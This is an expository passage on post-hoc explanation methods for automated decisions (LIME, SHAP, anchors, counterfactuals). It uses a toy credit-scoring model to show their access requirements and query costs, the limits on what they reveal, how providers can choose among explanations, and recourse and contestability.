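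### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", does not use the parameters at all. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to approximate any model near x with a short linear formula g. The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe x by components that a person can understand, such as the words in a text or patches of an image. Each component is 1 if present and 0 if removed.
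2. Create N variants of x by removing random sets of components.
3. Submit every variant z to the model and record the output f(z).
4. Give each variant a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D measures its distance from x and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Choose at most K components, and find the coefficients of g that minimise Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))².

The output is a list of up to K signed coefficients. The limit K keeps the explanation readable, even if the model uses thousands of components.

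The credit model has so few inputs that one can fit the linear formula directly to the features and use every possible applicant. Suppose first that only the applicant and the three people who each differ from her in one feature count. She scores 0.4. The score would be 0.1 without a steady income, and 0.6 with either a clean payment record or an address in postcode A. A linear formula can match all four scores exactly, with coefficients of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for income, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for payments and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for postcode.

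Now suppose all eight kinds of applicant count equally. Because every combination occurs once, each coefficient is the difference between two averages. Applicants in postcode A score (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.8)/4 = 0.45 on average, and the others score (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.6)/4 = 0.35. The coefficient for postcode is therefore 0.1, half its previous value. The same calculation gives 0.4 for income and leaves payments at 0.2.

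Depending on its weights, LIME can give any result between these two cases. If D is the ordinary straight-line distance, each changed feature multiplies a variant's weight by the same number, q = exp(−1/σ²). The coefficient for postcode is then 0.2/(1 + q), which is close to 0.2 when σ is small, 0.133 when q = 0.5, and close to 0.1 when σ is very large. The 0.2 describes people with a steady income, and the 0.1 is an average over people with and without one. Whoever runs LIME chooses σ, and a recipient who sees only the coefficients cannot tell its value.

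A linear explanation may also fit badly whatever the value of σ. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be so irregular near x that no linear explanation is faithful. They suggest measuring the error of g on the sampled variants and reporting it to the user, which requires no further queries.

LIME works with either scores or labels, since f(z) can be a probability or just 0 or 1. It mainly requires permission to submit many artificial inputs (N = 5,000 in the original experiments). On a laptop, explaining one prediction took under three seconds for a forest of 1,000 decision trees and about ten minutes for a large image classifier. The researchers ran both models on their own machine, with no query fees or limits.

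### SHAP

SHAP takes the difference between one person's score and the average score and divides it among the features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases this method on the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a payoff.

For any set J of features, let v(J) be the average score when the features in J have the applicant's values and the remaining features vary as they do in the population. When J is empty, v(J) is the population average. The eight values of v(J) for the refused applicant are as follows.

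| Features held at the applicant's values | Average score v |
|---|---|
| none | 0.40 |
| income | 0.60 |
| payments | 0.30 |
| postcode | 0.35 |
| income and payments | 0.50 |
| income and postcode | 0.50 |
| payments and postcode | 0.25 |
| all three | 0.40 |

For example, with income held at 1, the average is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.60.

A feature's SHAP value φⱼ is the average change in v when one adds that feature to the set, over all the orders in which one could add the features. With d features, the formula is

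φⱼ = Σ [|J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d!] × [v(J and j) − v(J)]

where the sum runs over all sets J that do not contain feature j. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one feature and 1/3 for the set of both other features. This gives

- income: 1/3 × 0.20 + 1/6 × 0.20 + 1/6 × 0.15 + 1/3 × 0.15 = +0.175
- missed payments: −0.10 in every order, so −0.10
- postcode: 1/3 × (−0.05) + 1/6 × (−0.10) + 1/6 × (−0.05) + 1/3 × (−0.10) = −0.075

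The three values sum to zero because the applicant's score equals the population average of 0.40. The lender still refuses her because its threshold is 0.5. The SHAP calculation doesn't use that threshold, so the values explain her score relative to the average, not why it falls short of approval.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up one number per feature, only this rule satisfies three conditions. The numbers plus the average output must equal the model's output. A feature missing from the input must receive zero. And if a change to the model never reduces a feature's contribution, whatever the other features are, that feature's attribution must not fall. The proof establishes how to divide the score once v is defined, but v depends on how one treats the features outside J.

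The original definition averages over people who share the applicant's values for the features in J. If most people with a steady income live in postcode A, fixing income also changes the mix of postcodes. A widely used alternative ignores such links and draws the other features from the whole population. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) calls this the interventional version. It is easier to compute, but it can combine the applicant's income with an address that nobody on that income has. The two versions agree in the credit model because its three features are independent.

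SHAP values also depend on the population. Suppose 80% of the lender's applicants had a steady income instead of half. The average score would rise to 0.52, and the refused applicant's SHAP values would become +0.07 for income, −0.10 for payments and −0.09 for postcode, although neither she nor the model had changed. An auditor who wants to reproduce a provider's SHAP values therefore needs the provider's sample of the population, or a very similar one.

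The original values match those from integrated gradients with the average applicant as the baseline, because the credit score is a sum of terms in which no feature is multiplied by itself. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which integrated gradients and the Shapley rule give different attributions. The function returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is 0 for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first number, whereas the Shapley rule attributes half to each.

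An exact calculation needs v for every set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, estimates the values from a sample of sets. Like LIME, it fits a weighted linear formula to the model's outputs, but Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. Kernel SHAP needs no access to the model's parameters, but it needs the model's score for each artificial mixture of the applicant's feature values and other people's.

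Someone with full access to a model can often compute SHAP values faster. For a model that only adds up weighted features, the SHAP value of a feature is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. For a points table, this is the comparison with the average applicant that American credit regulators described for refusal notices. Deep SHAP, a faster version for neural networks, works backwards through the network's layers, so it needs the network's parameters.

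It is unclear which other people a SHAP explanation covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use a general form of local explanation that pairs a region with a simple rule. They can fit the other attribution methods into this form, with gradients and LIME corresponding to a linear rule in a small region around x. They could not fit SHAP into it, because SHAP's definition supplies neither the region nor the rule.

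### Anchors

An anchor is a set of conditions under which a model almost always predicts the same label. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced the method two years after LIME, partly because readers of a LIME explanation cannot tell which other cases it applies to. One of the paper's anchors, for a model of loan defaults, is in effect "if the credit score is at most 649, predict a bad loan."

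Two quantities describe a rule A. Its precision is the share of people satisfying the rule who get the same label as x:

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A)

where f here means the label. Its coverage is the share of the population that satisfies the rule. The method looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision is at least τ, which the researchers set to 0.95. For the refused applicant, one can check every candidate against the table of eight applicants.

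| Conditions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5/8 | 1 |
| steady income | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| missed payments | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| outside postcode A | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| steady income, missed payments | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| steady income, outside postcode A | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| missed payments, outside postcode A | 1 | 1/4 |
| all three | 1 | 1/8 |

Two rules reach the required precision, and "missed payments and outside postcode A" has the larger coverage. The rule doesn't include a steady income because the lender refuses these applicants whether or not they have one.

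A real model has too many possible rules to check them all, so the program builds rules one condition at a time. It starts with the empty rule and tries adding each condition that is true of x. For each candidate rule, it draws people who satisfy the rule, submits them to the model and counts how many get the same label as x. A statistical procedure directs further queries to the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. The program keeps the best ten, extends them in the next round, and repeats this until it finds rules that meet the precision requirement with high confidence.

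Computing an anchor requires only the model's labels, but it requires many. To be 95% confident that a rule chosen in advance has a precision of at least 95%, an auditor needs at least 59 labels, all matching, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. But for a model with 315 inputs, the search would already have 315 candidate rules in its first round. Ribeiro and colleagues report that their explanations took between a few seconds and a few minutes, but warn that the procedure can require very many samples when two rules are nearly equally good.

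The person running the search must also choose where the sampled inputs come from. For tabular data, the researchers used an existing dataset. They held the features in the rule fixed and took all the other features from one real row, which preserves the relationships among those other features. Precision and coverage are then measured on that dataset and could differ for the people who apply.

Anchors can become long when a prediction is near the decision threshold. One man in an earnings dataset had a predicted probability of 0.57 of earning more than $50,000. His anchor had nine conditions, including his age bracket, race, sex, occupation and marital status. It was precise but applied to few other people. The researchers suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such cases.

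### Counterfactual explanations

In a counterfactual explanation, the changed input x′ should be as close to x as possible. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use the example of a person whom a lender refused on an income of £30,000 and would have approved on £45,000. They find x′ by minimising

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises a score that differs from the target y′, and the second penalises distance from x. The program solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough to the target. It also starts from several random points, because the search can get stuck. The different solutions can serve as alternative explanations.

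The result depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the changes in all features, after dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of people's values from the median value:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

A change to a feature then counts for less if that feature varies widely between people. Adding up the changes without squaring them also favours solutions that alter only a few features and are therefore easier to explain.

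For the refused applicant, changing either b or c to 1 raises the score to 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.6, so two counterfactuals need only one change. Since the population is evenly split on each feature, the MAD is 0.5 for both, and both changes have a distance of 1/0.5 = 2. The formula therefore ranks the clean payment record and the address in postcode A equally. The recommended distance also fails for many yes/no features. If more than half the population shares one value, the MAD is 0 and the formula divides by zero, so a practitioner has to substitute another scale.

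Wachter and colleagues tested their method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They looked for changes that would give five students an average predicted grade. With ordinary squared distance, the method produced race values such as 0.3 and −0.3, although the data used only 0 and 1. When they restricted race to those two values, the method produced an earlier grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. With the distance they recommended and the same restriction on race, earlier grades stayed the same and the exam score changed for all five students. For the two Black students, race also changed to white, which showed that the model used race in their predictions.

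This search uses gradients, which are normally computed from the model's parameters, despite the phrase "without opening the black box" in the paper's title. The person receiving the explanation does not have to see inside the model, but the person computing it usually does. Rawal and colleagues therefore list counterfactuals both among the methods that use a model's internals and among those that submit large numbers of artificial inputs.

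An outsider who sees only the labels can search for a counterfactual by changing features until the decision flips. With 315 yes/no features, there are 315 ways to change one, 49,455 ways to change two and about 5.2 million ways to change three. A search that stops early may find a valid counterfactual, but it may not be the closest. Günther and colleagues call the closest one a strong counterfactual, and any input with a different label a weak one. A weak one can be easy to find, such as a person with a clean record, a steady income and an address in postcode A who would receive a loan. But this tells the refused applicant little about which of her own circumstances mattered.

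### The access each method assumes

The methods can require four things: the model's parameters, its outputs, the ability to choose inputs freely, and data about the population. The last column of the table shows how much computation one explanation takes. The figures for LIME and SHAP are the defaults that Rawal and colleagues report for explaining text.

| Method | Parameters | Output | Artificial inputs | Population data | Work per explanation |
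|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | yes | score | none | no | 1 gradient |
| Integrated gradients | yes | score | points between the baseline and x | only if the baseline is an average | 20 to 300 gradients |
| LIME | no | score or label | random variants of x | depends on how one creates the variants | about 5,000 queries |
| SHAP (general version) | no | score or label | mixtures of x and other people | yes | about 500 queries |
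| Anchors | no | label | people who satisfy each candidate rule | yes, for tabular data | varies with the search |
| Counterfactual, gradient search | yes | score | points on the search path | yes, to scale the distance | varies with the search |
| Counterfactual, trial and error | no | label | changed versions of x | no, unless it scales the distance | 1 query per attempt |

Researchers call LIME, SHAP and anchors "model-agnostic" because they work on any type of model without using its internals. But instead of access to the parameters, they need near-unlimited queries, which a provider can make but an outside auditor usually cannot. An auditor with only recorded decisions cannot run any of these methods as designed on the real system, and would have to explain a model that mimics it or use a method that needs no new queries, such as Rule of Thumb.

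Rawal and colleagues identify three assumptions behind methods that change inputs and observe the effect:

- The system accepts new inputs.
- It treats artificial inputs as it treats real ones.
- Its outputs are continuous, and usually move when a few features change.

A deployed system can violate all three.

### Interfaces that return only labels

LIME and SHAP still produce numbers when the interface returns only "approve" or "refuse", but those numbers explain the label rather than a score. With approval coded as 1 and refusal as 0, the refused applicant's explanations show how much this difference matters.

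| Method and output | Income | Missed payments | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear fit, nearest inputs, scores | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Linear fit, nearest inputs, labels | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear fit, all eight inputs, scores | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Linear fit, all eight inputs, labels | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| SHAP, scores | +0.175 | −0.10 | −0.075 |
| SHAP, labels | +0.208 | −0.292 | −0.292 |

Explanations computed from the lender's labels always give missed payments and postcode equal attributions. The lender approves anyone who has a steady income and a clean payment record, an address in postcode A, or both, so the two features affect the label in the same way. Explanations computed from the scores give them different attributions, because a clean payment record improves everyone's score, while an address in postcode A improves it only for people with a steady income. Both sets of attributions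 are correct for the output they explain.

For other people, the labels of nearby cases don't show which features matter. Consider an applicant with no steady income, missed payments and an address outside postcode A. She scores 0.1, and no single change raises her score above 0.4. All her nearest neighbours are refused, so a linear fit to their labels gives every feature a coefficient of 0. The same fit to their scores gives income a coefficient of 0.3 and payments 0.2. An auditor with only labels could widen the region until it includes some approvals, but the fit would then describe people less like her.

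Text models can be hard to explain for the same reason. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies models that organisations can reach only through an interface. Its method removes one word at a time and measures how much the model's confidence in its original label falls. Removing one word from a long CV rarely turns a pass into a fail, so an auditor who saw only labels would usually record no effect for any word. The paper avoids this problem by assuming that the interface returns a probability for each label.

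### Query limits and cost

At the default settings that Rawal and colleagues report, SHAP needs 500 additional calls to the model to explain one decision, and LIME needs 5,000. An audit that explained 1,000 decisions would need 500,000 calls with SHAP or 5 million with LIME. The time and price below assume an interface that allows one call per second and charges either 0.1 cents or 10 cents per call.

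| Method | Calls for 1,000 decisions | Time | Cost at $0.001 per call | Cost at $0.10 per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 500,000 | 5.8 days | $500 | $50,000 |
| LIME | 5,000,000 | 58 days | $5,000 | $500,000 |

The cost of such methods depends on the price per call. Rawal and colleagues describe it as prohibitive, but at a tenth of a cent per call, a regulator could easily afford either method. The number of calls a system allows is often the harder limit. The researchers who audited the Italian car-insurance site made 7,680 queries, some by hand. That would have been enough for 15 explanations with SHAP or one with LIME.

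Local explanations can take a long time to compute even for someone who owns the model. Rawal and colleagues ran SHAP on a language model that predicts the outcomes of Indian court appeals, using a laptop without GPU acceleration. Each explanation took 1,320 seconds on average, so 1,000 of them would take about 15 days. A provider could shorten this by buying faster hardware, but an outsider would still have to wait for the interface to respond.

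Users can change the defaults, and a model with three yes/no features needs only eight queries. But fewer queries generally make the estimates less precise, and some applications require more. For tabular data, the general version of SHAP has to average predictions over several people for each set of features. With 500 sets and 50 people, one explanation could require 25,000 predictions.

Removing one word at a time takes far fewer queries: n + 1 for a text of n words, or 301 for a 300-word CV. This simpler method is not necessarily less stable, either. On 180 test cases with short film reviews and one small language model, Zhang and colleagues made minor edits to the text and checked whether the most important word changed. It changed in 59% of cases with their method and in 74% with LIME. This is a narrow comparison, and stability does not prove that an explanation is right, but it gives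 an auditor little reason to assume that the method requiring more queries is better. Removing words one at a time can, however, miss text that matters. If two phrases in a CV are each sufficient for a pass, removing either one has no effect, so both appear unimportant.

### Rejected and implausible inputs

Many deployed systems check what users enter. A quote form may reject a driver who claims to have held a licence for longer than she has been alive, and a lender may verify an applicant's identity before it calculates a score. If an auditor invents applicants by changing features at random, such systems will reject some of them, and the remaining inputs will no longer be the sample the method requires. If the form rejects every changed postcode, a linear fit cannot estimate a coefficient for postcode.

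Accepted inputs can be misleading too, because a model learns from real cases and its output for an impossible person may be arbitrary. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that if changing some pixels in an image lowers the score, those pixels may have been important, or the network may never have been trained on pictures like the altered one. They suspect the Shapley rule suffers from this problem, because it mixes parts of the input with parts of the baseline.

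The risk is even greater for counterfactual searches, because they look for small changes that flip the decision. In image classifiers, changes that people can barely see can flip it. Wachter and colleagues therefore insist that x′ be a possible case as well as a close one, and consider the problem unsolved for images and other complex data.

An auditor can produce fewer impossible combinations by taking replacement values from real people, as the anchors method does for tabular data. This requires population data, which the provider may also withhold. Some impossible combinations can still occur because the fixed values come from one person and the replacements from another.

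### Random outputs and model changes

All five methods treat f(x) as a fixed number. A language model's output may be partly random, so the same CV can pass once and fail the next time. If an auditor changes a word and the label flips, the change may not have caused the flip. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by setting the models to always produce the most probable output. A provider can do the same when it computes an explanation, but a customer of a finished product may not have access to that setting.

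The auditor can instead repeat each query and record how often the CV passes. Estimating a pass rate near one half to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 repetitions. Methods that compare two individual inputs need this precision, but LIME does not need it for every variant, because its linear fit averages over thousands of them. The pass rate also serves as a rough score between 0 and 1 when the interface returns only random labels.

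A provider may also update its model during the audit without telling anyone. Suppose an auditor of the credit model first queries the four kinds of applicant outside postcode A, who score 0.35 on average. The lender then adds 0.1 to everybody's score. When the auditor queries the four kinds of applicant inside postcode A, their average is 0.55 instead of 0.45. The linear fit over all eight now gives postcode a coefficient of 0.2, twice the correct value.

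Querying in random order makes it less likely that an update coincides with the queries that vary one feature. The auditor can also resubmit the same application at regular intervals, which would reveal this particular update immediately. This check would miss an update that affected only other kinds of applicant, so a long audit needs control applications from several kinds of applicant.

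## What a truthful explanation tells its recipient

If the provider is honest and has computed its explanation correctly, a refused applicant learns something true about the model. But she usually also wants to infer from it how the model treats people like her, what she could change before she applies again, or whether she has grounds to contest the decision. These conclusions often require knowledge she does not have.

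### Which models an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues treat an explanation as evidence about an unknown model. The recipient's background knowledge is a set F of functions that the model might be, such as all decision trees. Once she learns her own score or label, only the functions that agree with it remain. Once she also has the explanation, only the functions for which that explanation would be correct remain. For a model f and a person x₀, the two sets are

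- F_predict: all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)
- F_explain: all g in F_predict for which the explanation given for f at x₀ is also correct.

We compare the sets by drawing n people at random from the population and listing every combination of predictions that the functions in each set could give them. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, F_explain allows fewer combinations than F_predict. It is uninformative if the two lists are identical with probability 1 for every n.

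This is a stricter test than faithfulness. An explanation that only repeats the applicant's score is faithful but rules out no functions. Ruling out a few functions is not enough either. A decision tree's score changes only at its cut-offs, so its gradient is 0 for almost everyone. A reported gradient of 0 rules out trees with a cut-off exactly at the applicant's values. But moving that cut-off very slightly gives a tree that fits the report and makes the same predictions for everyone in the sample.

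In the small credit model, an explanation can rule out many possibilities. Suppose the refused applicant knows that the lender uses only the three yes/no features and gives the same decision to applicants whose features match. There are eight kinds of applicant, and her refusal fixes the label of one, so 2⁷ = 128 tables of labels remain possible.

| What the applicant learns | Tables still possible |
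|---|---|
| Only that the lender refused her | 128 |
| The lender would have approved her with a clean payment record | 64 |
| The lender refuses everyone with missed payments outside postcode A | 64 |
| Either a clean record or an address in postcode A would have been enough | 32 |
| Her SHAP values, computed from the labels | 1 |

The last row assumes that she also knows how the SHAP calculation works and that the population is evenly split on each feature. Her SHAP value for income is then 5/24, or about 0.208. This is the highest value income can have for a refused applicant of her kind. It occurs only if the lender approves all other applicants with a steady income and refuses everyone without one, so she can work out the whole table from this one number.

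She can conclude this much because she already knew a lot about the model. Few recipients know which features a model uses, and features such as exact income can take far more than two values.

### Results for complex and simple models

Günther and colleagues prove results for both large and small sets F, assuming continuous features.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows that |
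|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope | both the slope and the rate at which it changes have limits |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a limited depth |
| Anchor with a precision below 1 | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a limited depth |
| Anchor with a precision of 1 | – | the model is a decision tree, even one of unlimited depth |
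| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | any continuous function, or a tree of any depth | the tree has a limited depth, or the slope has a limit and the provider also reports the counterfactual's score |
| Closest counterfactual | – | the model is a continuous function or a tree, even a very complex one |

A perfect anchor and a closest counterfactual are informative because each establishes the label throughout a region. Everyone who satisfies a perfect anchor gets the recipient's label, and so does everyone nearer to her than the closest counterfactual. An ordinary counterfactual establishes the label of only one point. In practice, search programs rarely guarantee that the counterfactual they return is the closest.

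The negative result for SHAP holds even for models that add up a separate function of each feature. For such a model, SHAP recovers exactly how much the applicant's income contributed to her score, compared with the average contribution. But if the function for income can be arbitrarily complex, she learns nothing definite about how much any other income level would contribute.

The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, as long as their rules do not overlap). Recipients therefore cannot solve the problem by pooling their letters, although each letter adds a known decision.

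"Uninformative" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Suppose a provider truthfully reports an anchor with a precision of 95%. A person picked at random from those who satisfy the rule then has a 95% chance of being refused by the lender, which is useful to know. But the definition is based only on which predictions remain possible, not on how likely they are. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold only with high probability to future research. Their theorems show that the recipient cannot be certain about any particular group of other people, even if the provider is honest.

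### Why a gradient can reveal so little

The proof for gradients starts with a lender that scores applicants on exact income and other continuous features. A refused applicant knows that the score varies smoothly, that hers is 0.4, and that at her feature values it rises by 0.02 per €1,000 of income.

Suppose we sample any number of other people at random and take any smooth function g that gives the applicant 0.4. With probability 1, nobody in the sample has exactly her values, so we can draw a circle around her that excludes them all. We can then build a new function that equals g outside the circle, has her score and the reported gradient at her values, and changes smoothly in between. This function fits everything the lender told her and gives everyone in the sample the same score as g. Every combination of predictions for the sample that was possible before the explanation is therefore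 still possible.

The patch works only because the slope can change arbitrarily fast. If its rate of change were limited, the patch would have to cover a larger region and would alter the scores of people nearby.

### What a provider could add

The applicant could use the gradient to predict her score if she also knew a limit on how fast the slope changes. Suppose the lender adds that the slope changes by at most 0.001 for each extra €1,000 of income. If she earned €10,000 more, her score would rise by about 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, with an error of at most ½ × 0.001 × 10² = 0.05. Her new score would be between 0.55 and 0.65, so the lender would approve her.

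For a counterfactual, the provider could report the score at the changed input and a limit on the slope. If the applicant would score 0.6 on an income of €45,000, and the score never changes by more than 0.02 per €1,000, then the lender would approve her on any income from €40,000 to €50,000. The limit has to be reasonably tight, because if the score could change by 0.5 per €1,000, the counterfactual would cover only incomes within €200 of €45,000.

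For tree models, the provider could disclose the depth, but this too can be useless in practice. Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model adds up the outputs of 500 trees of up to nine questions each, so one could write it as a single tree at most 4,500 questions deep. The proof that SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth relies on samples of more than 2^K people, where K is the depth. For a depth of 4,500, that number has over 1,300 digits, so the proof doesn't show that anyone could use the information in an explanation.

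### Attributions and changes to a single feature

An applicant may care less about other people than about her own score if one feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined whether attributions can answer that question. Their main theorem covers any method with two properties that SHAP and integrated gradients share:

- The attributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the baseline or average score.
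- If the model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Suppose a user wants to tell from the attributions whether a small increase in income would raise or lower the score. The sensitivity of the rule she uses is the lowest probability, over all models whose score falls, that it correctly answers "lower". Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all models whose score rises, that it correctly answers "raise". Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently rich set of models, such as reasonably large neural networks, sensitivity and specificity sum to at most 1 for any rule, which is no better than a coin toss.

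Suppose a model's only feature is income. If the score is 0.1 at the baseline income and 0.4 at the applicant's income, the attribution has to be +0.3, whether the score is still rising at her income or peaked at a lower income and is now falling.

A zero attribution can mislead in the same way. If the baseline is 0 for every feature, integrated gradients gives the refused applicant's payment record an attribution of 0, even though a clean record would have got her approved.

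The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and compared the change in output with the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing, both at finding the direction that raised the output and at identifying features that mattered. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

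Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that a gradient reliably shows whether a sufficiently small change to a feature matters. This is consistent with Günther and colleagues' result, because a "sufficiently small" change can be smaller than the distance to any real person. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed input, which a provider can easily do. If an applicant asks what would happen with €5,000 more income, the provider can answer her better by running the model once than by giving her a table of attributions.

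### Choosing among correct explanations

The refused applicant would have been approved with either a clean payment record or an address in postcode A. These two counterfactuals are equally close to her actual data, so the lender can truthfully mention either one.

Bordt and colleagues argue that this freedom is unavoidable because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. It has scores, slopes and distances to the threshold, and every explanation method summarises some of these and omits others. If the provider and the recipient have opposing interests, the provider can choose the summary that suits it.

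There can be many explanations to choose from. Using a common type of black-box model on the German Credit dataset, which describes loan applicants by 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. They also used four attribution methods to explain one prediction about a person's income. One version of SHAP gave the first of the 12 features a large attribution, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth feature highest.

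The provider can also influence the result by choosing the comparison data. In an example with two population groups, Bordt and colleagues moved almost all the SHAP attribution from one feature to another by comparing a person with everyone instead of only her own group. The effect is milder in the small credit model, where the comparison group affects only whether the postcode ties with missed payments or ranks below them.

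A regulator could reduce this freedom by prescribing the method, its settings and the comparison group. Bordt and colleagues object that there is no objective ground for preferring one reasonable method to another. That is true, but prescribing any reasonable method can stop providers from choosing case by case. Providers could still choose the model.

### Equally accurate models

Several different models can be equally accurate, which researchers call model multiplicity. If such models make conflicting predictions about the same person, the term is predictive multiplicity. But explanations can differ even when the models make identical decisions. Suppose the lender swaps the roles of payments and postcode in its formula:

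score = 0.1 + 0.3a + 0.2c + 0.2ab

Both models give each of the eight kinds of applicant the same label, so they are equally accurate regardless of which applicants repay. But the refused applicant's SHAP values for missed payments and postcode swap, to −0.075 and −0.10 respectively, which makes postcode the leading reason. A lender using this formula could switch to the original and make the payment record the leading reason without changing any decision.

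Models trained on real data can differ in both their decisions and their explanations. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that performed similarly and agreed on 94% of predictions. Even when both models made the same prediction for a person, their SHAP explanations could differ considerably. On the German Credit dataset, fewer than half of a typical person's counterfactuals for one model also worked for another model that had made the same decision.

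Such differences can arise without any intention to mislead. *Signal or noise?* (2026) describes neural networks that were trained to classify electrocardiograms using the same data and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting point of training. All the networks performed well, but the correlation between their attributions averaged only 0.52. That figure may not carry over to loan applications, but it shows that an attribution can depend on an arbitrary detail of training that no recipient would consider a reason for the decision.

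### Explanations as advice

Recourse means giving a person advice that she can follow to get a different decision. Counterfactuals suit this purpose because the lender will approve an applicant who reaches exactly the values in a correct counterfactual, provided the lender has not changed the model.

But people seldom reach exactly those values. A counterfactual that specifies an income of €45,000 does not guarantee approval at €46,000. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with a random forest whose decision changes back a short distance from the counterfactual. Changing one feature can also affect others, as when a person who earns more also saves more. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, note that counterfactual methods often ignore such connections and so may recommend unrealistic changes.

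Following advice can also change the decision without changing anything that matters to the lender. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe successful recourse as changing both the decision and the underlying fact, so that the applicant gets the loan and then repays it. A better payment record might achieve both, whereas moving to postcode A would change the decision but barely affect the chance of repayment.

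An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the refusal was correct, at least for now, while one who contests it claims that it was wrong. As Huang and Grote point out, they need different counterfactuals. Advice should involve things the applicant can change, such as savings, whereas a complaint of discrimination usually concerns things she cannot easily change, such as race or age. A letter that mentions only her payment record gives her something to improve, but no basis for a complaint about her postcode.

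### Grounds for contesting a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should make a provider, by its own standards, reverse a decision. A lender, for example, wants to approve people who will repay but cannot know in advance who will. It therefore estimates each applicant's probability of repayment from their features and approves those above a threshold. Errors can enter at several points in this process, so there are four levels of contestability, listed here from strongest to weakest.

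| Level | What the recipient can show |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would in fact repay |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true features, and the true probability of repayment for people with those features, call for a different decision |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about someone with similar features |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimated probability is wrong for someone with similar features |

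Only normative and epistemic contestability give the lender a reason to reverse this particular refusal. The weaker levels also apply to most correct decisions, because almost every model makes errors near almost every applicant.

Explanations are supposed to help because people can compare them with common sense. In a German Credit example from Freiesleben and colleagues, the model refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive coefficient. Most people would expect a larger request to reduce the chance of approval, so both explanations suggest that something is wrong with the model.

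The refusal may still have been correct. If two nearly identical applicants deserve the same decision and the model treats them differently, one of the decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues construct an example in which people with a feature value x repay with probability x, and the correct approval threshold is a probability of 0.5. The model wrongly estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5, so it refuses a person at 0.2 but would approve her at 0.26. Refusing her was correct because her true chance of repaying is 20%, and approving her at 0.26 would have been an error because her chance would still be only 26%.

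The paper proves similar results for two other combinations. If LIME's linear formula fits well enough, a coefficient with the wrong sign shows only that some estimated probability nearby is wrong. An anchor that conflicts with a sound reason for approval shows that some decision nearby is wrong, if the two rules overlap enough. All three results assume that the recipient's intuition is correct.

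The German Credit case is extreme. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately let the decision tree grow without limit, then picked the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. The tree was right in 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70%. A lender that tested its model properly would be unlikely to use this tree, but the logical point does not depend on the model's quality.

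Relying on intuition can also lead people to see a mistake where there is none. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) reviews research showing that SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals can all assign importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose a lender measures income in a way that overstates it in expensive regions, and regional prices are unrelated to repayment. A good model would subtract the price effect to measure income better. A correct explanation would then list regional prices as a factor, and the applicant might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model had made a mistake.

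### Evidence beyond explanations

Freiesleben and colleagues propose that recipients should have access to evidence about predictive multiplicity, incorrect data and relevant facts that the model ignored.

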